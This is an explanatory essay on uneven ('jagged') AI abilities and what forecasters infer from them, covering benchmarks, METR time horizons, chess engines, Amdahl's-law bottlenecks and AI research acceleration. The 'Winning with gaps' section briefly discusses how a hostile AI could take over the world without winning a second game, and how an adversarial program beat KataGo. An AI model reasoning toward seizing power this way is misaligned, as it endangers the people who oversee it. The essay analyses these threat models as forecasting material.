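Suppose two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 15 wrong answers, and if the second guesses on 4%, it gives one wrong answer. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the first model a score of about 60 and the second a score of 74.

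In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest guessing rate, at 4%. The next lowest, at 8%, is a very small model that can't store nearly as much knowledge. Declining to answer when unsure is therefore a separate ability from having a lot of knowledge. The ranking covers only models, so it doesn't show whether an expert would guess more or less often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

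### Scores by domain

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure an AI's full range of abilities. It divides general intelligence into ten domains, following a widely used theory of human mental abilities, and adapts tests designed for people. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
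|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with gains in seven of the ten domains. Scores in the other three didn't change, including long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero. The standard deviation across domains rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, so GPT-5 was slightly less even than GPT-4. The scale also understates the unevenness, because a model can't score above 10 in a domain however far it surpasses people. Both models are now well out of date.

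Hendrycks and colleagues tested narrow abilities because a model may pass a broader test by using a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model that stores nothing between conversations can still seem to remember a project if its user supplies the notes each time. The model is using its ability to read long texts in place of long-term memory, much as chess engines used search in place of strategic judgement. This works until the notes become too long or the user leaves something out.

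The total has a similar problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that it is an arithmetic mean, so points in one domain make up for missing points in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give both models zero. The arithmetic mean is reasonable when abilities can substitute for one another, but it overstates ability for work that needs all of them.

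Prunty, Tešić and colleagues built profiles of six AI systems in August 2026 for *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026). They compare their approach to the high jump. We can predict an athlete's result at any height if we know they can clear two metres, but not if we know only that they cleared 85% of all bars.

Prunty and colleagues defined 18 capabilities, covering memory, self-control and planning, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for each one, and a language model used these scales to rate how much of each capability a benchmark question demands. They could then estimate the level at which each system starts to fail.

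The systems' performance varied more from one capability to another than from one model family to another. This suggests that models from different developers have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses, at somewhat different levels, perhaps because developers use similar training data and methods.

The levels are hard to compare across capabilities, though. Prunty and colleagues set them partly by intuition about how many people could meet each demand, and they haven't yet profiled any people. A dip in the profile could mean that the model is weak at that capability or that the scale for it is strict.

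### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares domains by how long their tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the length of the task and $h$ the horizon. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and on METR's software tasks it averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on 77% of 25-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

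METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to existing benchmarks:

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

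A model that could do a software task of an hour or two could therefore handle only a minute or two of clicking through menus. One possible reason was a single weak skill, clicking accurately. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on a second benchmark that gives the model the page's underlying text, where inaccurate clicking may not be the explanation.

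AI was further behind on physical tasks. METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Models are also uneven within a single domain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on task length, its results on these tasks would have been much more similar.

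These horizons are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no data on how long their tasks take people, so METR had to estimate those times, and AI is relatively good at most of the domains it examined. METR's software tests have also become too easy. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, and the best models had reached about that level by May 2026.

### Language models at chess

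Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tested language models on 3,500 chess questions in five categories:

| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Structural | Apply the rules, such as listing legal moves or updating the board after up to 15 moves |
| Motifs | Spot patterns such as pins and forks |
| Short tactics | Find the first move of a puzzle whose solution is shorter than six plies |
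| Position judgment | Choose Stockfish's evaluation from a list |
| Semantic | Choose the expert comment that fits the position |

The language models showed persistent weaknesses in all five categories. The weakness in the first category sets them apart from chess engines, which keep track of the board perfectly. A language model receives the position as a line of text and can lose track of where the pieces are, so some of its mistakes in the harder categories may come from misreading the board.

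The raw scores in the third and fourth categories aren't directly comparable as measures of tactics and strategy. In one version of the judgement task, the model chooses from five evaluations, so random guessing would score 20%, whereas a random move rarely solves a puzzle. Stockfish's evaluation may also depend on a long tactical line, so a model with sound strategic judgement could still choose the wrong answer.

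In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe a related failure in leading models from late 2025. They asked each model to write a web page for practising three endgames in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but most often supplied impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn to move while Black was already in check.

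A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable but would at least look at the positions. The page also loaded a chess library that could have checked them. Mineault and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of self-monitoring. They think models learn this skill poorly because training data rarely includes people's private checking and second thoughts. They warn that newer models may no longer make this error.

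The models' basic design is probably not the obstacle. DeepMind's searchless network is also a transformer, and it plays blitz at grandmaster level after training only on chess.

### Are the gaps closing?

To answer this, we need a measure of unevenness that can be compared across generations of models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one based on how much people vary. For each task $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across $N$ tasks:

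$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

They cap each $z_i$ at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate the index. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of zero. Their example uses two tasks, a maths contest and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Maths | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
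|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is more even because it improved much more at the puzzles than in the maths contest, where Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 14.25 out of 15 and there was almost no room to improve. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however much its abilities differed beyond what the tests can measure. So when a benchmark becomes too easy, unevenness can seem to shrink even if it hasn't.

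Some of the gaps have closed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series as the visual puzzles. Computer use has also improved, but OpenAI reports a score of only 72.6% on a newer version of one of the benchmarks METR used, up from 65.7% for an earlier model.

In METR's 2025 figures, computer use appeared to be keeping pace with software, about two years behind. Its horizon was fifty times shorter, a gap of between five and six doublings, which take nearly two years at four months each. If both horizons double at the same rate, that ratio stays the same, even though models soon become good at any particular task. Self-driving was falling further behind because its doubling time was much longer.

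One difference between models and people seems not to have shrunk. Mineault and colleagues divide the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds half the time. For leading models, this ratio has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, while the length at which they succeed half the time has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people, the ratio is 0.04. If a model had the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of work, the ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32.

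A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's curve, if a model and a person each succeed on half of one-hour tasks, the model would succeed on about 8% of 16-hour tasks and the person on about 23%. People may do better because they notice their mistakes and recover. But METR says the people it hired often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the human figure is doubtful.

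### Knowledge as a bridge with uneven spans

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains how a model can improve steadily and remain just as uneven. He places all possible questions along a line. The model knows the correct answer at certain points and has to estimate the answers in between. The main assumption is that these points are scattered at random, so some gaps are much longer than others. Gans also assumes that correct answers vary irregularly along the line. At a position $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is then

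$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8.

Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, users run into a model's weaknesses more often than a simple average over gaps would suggest.

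Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Errors halve everywhere, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Larger models could therefore become more reliable on every kind of question and still fail in surprising places. Users usually can't see where those places are. Karpathy wrote that "it's not always obvious which is which" in a post quoted in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026).

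Models from different developers seem to share the same weaknesses, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. Random scattering doesn't explain these patterns, though it does explain why a model can answer one question correctly and fail on a similar one. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a model that fits these facts better. They assume that training has a fixed optimization budget, most of which goes to the abilities that the training objective rewards. In their model, abilities that the objective barely rewards stay weak until developers add training aimed at them.

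### One factor behind most scores

Studies that compare many models seem to contradict this unevenness, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. A single component captured 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60% when people take batteries of mental tests.

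Larger samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, using a related method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half in a more varied set of benchmarks. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind.

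Part of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models. Newer models are better at almost everything, which raises the correlations even if the abilities are barely related.

Krakauer also analysed models from separate periods, using four benchmarks. The main component captured 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The last group contained only four models, too few to establish that abilities are becoming less correlated.

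Even a very strong general factor is compatible with very uneven models. Here are three imaginary models, with scores in human standard deviations above or below the average person:

| Model | Maths | Long-term memory | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| B | +1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| C | +2 | −1 | 1.5 |

Maths and memory are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet every model is three standard deviations better at maths than at memory. The analysis compares models with each other, but jaggedness is measured relative to people. Krakauer also rescales each benchmark to have the same average before looking for components, which removes the difference that makes these models jagged. An ability on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to the analysis.

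Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

Epoch AI's second component gives slight support to the second explanation, though it was only borderline significant. It separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced maths. The models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at maths.

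### Surges or a rising tide

The remaining question is whether models gain abilities one after another or improve at everything together. MIT FutureTech's April 2026 announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, contrasts its own findings with METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 pieces of work based on a US government list of job tasks. People with experience in each job rated the results from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time.

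Task length made little difference. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, to about 53%. With METR's average slope of 0.6, the success rate would fall to about 17%.

Newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Average success rates varied only moderately between types of work, from 50% in legal jobs to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the written part of the work.

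The difference in slope largely determines whether progress looks like a surge. For a model to go from a 10% success rate to 90%, its odds of success have to rise 81-fold. With METR's slope, that takes a little over seven doublings of the horizon, or about two and a half years at four months each. At the rate Mertens and colleagues estimate, it would take about 12 years.

The two estimates may both be right for the tasks behind them, which the researchers selected differently. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so their results cover only work where models were already useful. When METR compared domains, it left out benchmarks where task length had little effect on success. It required a slope of at least 0.25, which would have excluded the tasks in the MIT study, where the slope was about 0.08.

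The MIT study also judged single pieces of written work. MIT FutureTech's announcement mentions that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Suppose a project needs ten pieces of work, all of them acceptable, and a model's chance of success is the same and independent for each:

| Success on each piece | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
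| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model that improves steadily at the pieces of a project would seem to make no progress on whole projects at first, and then improve very quickly. The effect is weaker in real projects, because a person or the model can notice a bad piece and redo it.

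## What forecasters conclude from uneven ability

Forecasters mostly agree that AI's abilities are uneven, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Some expect AI to pass slowly through the human range because each skill arrives at a different time. Others expect a jump in overall ability when the last important weakness disappears, or think AI could overpower people without ever losing its weaknesses.

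### A slow passage through the human range

Grace's 2015 argument that AI would cross the range of human ability slowly was based on more than chess. Go programs were following a similar path, and backgammon programs had taken about two decades. Machine translation and self-driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The tasks that machines had mastered within a few years were mostly narrow or easy, such as arithmetic. Grace inferred that general AI would take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

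Grace's inference holds for AI's average skill level but not for a job that needs every skill. Suppose a job requires expertise in ten skills, AI takes two years to go from beginner to expert at each, and it starts on a new one every year. Its average level rises gradually over 11 years, but its weakest skill goes from beginner to expert in the last two, and it can't do the job until the end of year 11.

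Grace also gave two reasons why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than chess engines did. First, progress in board games may have come mostly from hardware, while general AI may depend more on better algorithms or more data. Second, the methods people use to think may gain more from extra computing power than chess programs do. Grace estimated that chess programs gain 30 to 60 rating points each time hardware doubles, and that doubling the size of a human brain would add very roughly 300.

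The brain figure depends on several guesses. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10% and a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so doubling a brain would increase its size by about seven standard deviations and intelligence by perhaps two. If intelligence explains half the variation in chess strength, the doubling would add about 300 rating points. But a change of seven standard deviations is far outside the range of real brains, and Grace called the correlations problematic. The engine figure is more reliable, though slightly below the 70 points that the Swedish testers measured.

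A commenter on Grace's piece raised another problem. The gap between a beginner and a grandmaster comes partly from years of practice at chess, so the time engines took to cross it doesn't measure how wide the human range of general intelligence is.

AI has since gone from weak to strong much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. This took about three years, compared with 49 for chess.

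The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. So AI crossed the range of human ability quickly in solving well-defined problems, but not in everything mathematicians do. Solving those problems is still a broad and difficult task, and a forecast based on the chess record would have been wrong by decades.

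### How one slow step limits the whole

Amdahl's law gives the exact limit that an unimproved step puts on a whole process. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose AI helps with 99% of the work, so $p$ = 0.99:

| Speed-up on the 99% | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.2 times |
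| 100 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 91 times |
| Unlimited | 100 times |

If AI can speed up all but one day of the work in a 100-day project, the project will still take at least one day, so AI can make it at most 100 times as fast.

Critics have used this argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up enormously. One critic imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and no real help with the other ten, research can become at most 100 times faster, because those ten make up at least 1% of the work.

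The scenario's later milestones need more than that. This table shows how much of the work could still go at human speed at each milestone, even if AI made everything else instant:

| Milestone in *AI 2027* | Speed-up of AI research | Largest share without help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 0.4% |
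| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | 0.05% |

Defenders of the scenario reply that its milestones already allow for this. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, a system must do the whole job of the best human researcher, do it faster, and be cheap enough to run in many copies. A system that was useless at ten out of 200 activities wouldn't qualify unless those ten hardly mattered.

The limit also depends on speed. If AI is only as good as people at the ten activities but works 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Speed doesn't help where AI's work is too poor to use. As the critic pointed out, many very fast systems that choose bad experiments might not be worth much.

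The reply succeeds, but the disagreement is now about dates. *AI 2027* estimates that people working without AI's help would need between 1.5 and 10 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The critic thought this was too short because building better models involves a wide range of work, from collecting data to testing for safety. If a milestone requires AI to be superhuman at every important skill, forecasters can't date it by extrapolating from the skill AI is best at.

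People have bottlenecks too. Suppose a research programme has 199 tasks that take people a year each and one that takes them 100 years, and teams can work on all of them at once. People would need 100 years to finish the programme. An AI that is half as fast at the short tasks but 100 times as fast at the long one would need two years. The critic answered that no single task dominates AI research in this way.

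Chess did work a little like this example, though. The best players' main weakness was occasional blunders, and engines gained a lot by almost never blundering.

### Jumps when a weakness disappears

In his essay on the shape of AI, Ethan Mollick starts from the same limit but expects sudden progress. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for the one technical or social problem that holds a whole system back. AI companies concentrate on such problems, and when they fix one, everything it held back improves at once.

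Mollick's main example is presentations. Language models could already summarise a book for a slide deck, but they had to write code to draw the slides, and the results were dull. In late 2025, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, so the models' ability to choose and condense material suddenly became much more useful.

Amdahl's law makes the same prediction if we follow a task through time. Suppose a task takes 100 hours, and AI takes over one part after another and does each instantly:

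| Hours people still work | Speed-up so far |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 times |
| 10 | 10 times |
| 4 | 25 times |
| 1 | 100 times |

If a task takes a person 100 hours, automating the first 50 just doubles the speed. Once four hours of human work are left, automating three of them quadruples it. A forecaster who looked only at the early stages would conclude that AI hardly mattered.

Mollick's essay gives a medical example of how much it can matter when AI can't do a small part of a job. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies. This took two days instead of about 12 years of human work, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

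Twelve work-years is about 3,000 working days. If the remaining cases took an expert only 1% of that time, the project would need 30 more days, and the speed-up would drop from 1,500 times to 94.

The chess record contains few jumps of this kind. The error-cost model produces one only because it holds strategy fixed until the last step, whereas real programmers improved search and evaluation together, and engine ratings rose fairly steadily. Poker programs succeeded without learning to read opponents, which was supposed to be their bottleneck. So fixing a weakness produces a jump only if the task requires the missing ability and the weakness remained unsolved while everything else improved.

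These conditions are hard to check in advance. At the end of 2025, Mollick suggested memory, learning on the job and physical action as possible next bottlenecks, and warned that there would be little notice before companies solved them. Almost a year later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still listed basic learning abilities among the things models lack. Mollick gave no dates, so this doesn't refute him, but a forecast of a jump at an unknown time is hard to test.

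Better AI can't remove every bottleneck either. Mollick notes that even with ten times as many good ideas for drugs, companies would still have to recruit patients, monitor them and wait for regulators. Laboratory work may be another bottleneck. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall writes that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the lab.

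### Winning with gaps

All these arguments assume that a weakness in one area limits a system's overall ability. Stockfish is a counterexample, since it would beat any person even if it misjudged every fortress. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* applies this to AI risk, predicting that an AI better than people at everything except one set of visual puzzles would still be quite capable of taking over the world.

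Chess history supports the general point better than some accounts suggest. Engines with handwritten evaluation functions had probably been clearly ahead of people for about 14 years before Stockfish got its neural network. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, argues instead that engines truly outclassed people only after neural networks added some judgement to their calculation.

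Newman argues more broadly that AI overtakes people first where human brains are inefficient, and that it makes up for weaker judgement with speed and scale. This fits the chess record better. Multiplication is an extreme case, because a cheap smartphone can do more long multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. In chess, people's judgement is good enough to keep the contest closer, but a machine still gains from examining thousands of lines of play.

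A chess engine's weakness in handling fortresses can stay harmless because fortresses are rare and a strong engine usually wins before one appears. A weakness becomes dangerous when an opponent can deliberately create the positions that expose it, as the program trained to beat the Go engine KataGo did. Beating people who play normally is therefore weak evidence that a system could beat people who know its flaws.

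People in a real conflict with an AI might not get the chance to learn its weaknesses. The attack on the Go program KataGo came from practice against a fixed copy of it. A hostile AI might not give its opponents a fixed copy to study or a second game.

The kind of weakness also matters. Failing at visual puzzles might not stop an AI from seizing power, but being unable to maintain its electricity supply might, unless it could get people to do that work. The Stockfish comparison shows that a system can win without being better at everything, but it doesn't show which abilities an AI would need outside a board game.

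### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far gains in one programming skill reach the final product. They combined public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with data on when more than 100,000 developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, so the comparison group was less likely to be using AI privately.

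The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
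| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. MIT Sloan quotes a professor who has heard that developers can finish a day's work in minutes. Both reports can be true because writing code is only one step towards a release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that a stage needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, while at one, adding more of either could raise output without limit.

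With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weight on both inputs, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, a stage's output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the output of the previous stage and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1. If $A$ doubles, $Y$ rises by 21%. If $A$ becomes unlimited, $Y$ still rises by only 26%. This is close to the weakest-link case in the theory of chess errors, and the limit applies again at every later stage.

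It is less clear whether the bottleneck lies in the AI or in the organisation around it. Demirer and colleagues point to the people who review code and launch products. A company with too few reviewers won't release much more software however fast its agents write. But companies need reviewers partly because AI code isn't reliable enough to release unchecked. If it were, or if AI could review code well, they could release more without hiring anyone. Demirer and colleagues expect future progress to depend on better models and on the spread of AI to later stages of the work.

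Some of the drop in the table may not come from any bottleneck. Most of the fall from 17.3 to 2.8 happens before anyone reviews a pull request, so that part could simply reflect longer code. Unlike a chess game, a release is not a fixed unit, so developers may also add more features to each one instead of releasing more often.

Customers may also be a limit. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

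Researchers could separate the causes better by letting some teams release AI-written code after automatic checks alone, while others kept human review, and then counting releases and serious faults. If releases rose and faults didn't, human review was the bottleneck. If faults rose too, the AI's reliability would be at least part of the problem.

Chess has no equivalent of this process, because an engine that finds a better move can play it at once. The chess record may therefore be a reasonable guide to how quickly machines acquire skills, but it is a poor guide to how quickly organisations benefit from those skills.

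### Forecasts in November 2026

Forecasters now disagree mostly about AI research, because progress there could help fix AI's other weaknesses. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

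Patel accepts that AI is very uneven, and even says it is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace Patel's video editor. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen. Labs care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it. An AI that is good at this one kind of work could produce models that are better at everything else.

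Patel discusses the objection that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty. A lab can easily improve a score without improving the ability it cares about. Patel answers that some measures are quite general, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. This is reasonable for abilities with a clear score, but less convincing for work such as running a company, where people may not know for years whether a decision was right.

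Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks the chance is over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about a bottleneck outside the AI's own skills. Kokotajlo expects better AI to keep speeding up AI research. For this to go very far quickly, AI researchers would have to get much more out of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect that, but does expect rapid progress in particular abilities, including AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam by next year.

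The best public evidence comes from METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their results: Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

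Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. If software and computing power each supplied half of earlier progress, and only software sped up, it would have to improve three times as fast. Software progress also needs computing power for experiments, and if experiments matter as much as labour, labour must speed up nine times (three squared). Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and gets roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

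The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the same assumptions require software to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to be about 3.2 times as large, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, which is one in Cotra's model. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, even unlimited labour would make software progress only 1.26 times as fast. So if METR's estimate is right and AI caused most of the change, AI research is probably less limited by its slowest input than software releases are.

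Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, and puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the bottleneck finding, which matters most to the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

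### Which measure to track

Someone following AI progress could track its best sub-skill, its worst, or its results on whole tasks. In chess, these would have given very different dates:

| Measure | When engines passed the best people |
|---|---|
| Short tactics | About 1989 to 1995 |
| Whole games at tournament speed | 1997 to about 2006 |
| Recognising fortresses | Much later, if at all |

Whole games were the right measure for predicting when engines would beat the champion. Engines did well on tactical tests about a decade before they beat him, but forecasters couldn't tell from those tests how long the wait would be. Engines still couldn't handle fortresses when they beat the champion, so anyone waiting for that skill would have missed the event.

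AI agents now show similarly uneven ability at AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. A forecaster who chose only one of these figures could make research agents look nearly finished or barely useful.

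Activity is an even weaker guide to overall progress. Patel notes that daily agent use by the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

Forecasters should therefore look first at whole-task results, but these are expensive to collect, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A stall in progress can also mislead forecasters, as the short deadlock between engines and the best chess players did.

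An AI system's best sub-skill deserves separate attention when it is enough on its own to do harm or change an industry. Its worst sub-skill matters when a task can't be done without it, and a forecaster then needs to know which steps people still do, how long those steps take, and whether better AI could take them over.
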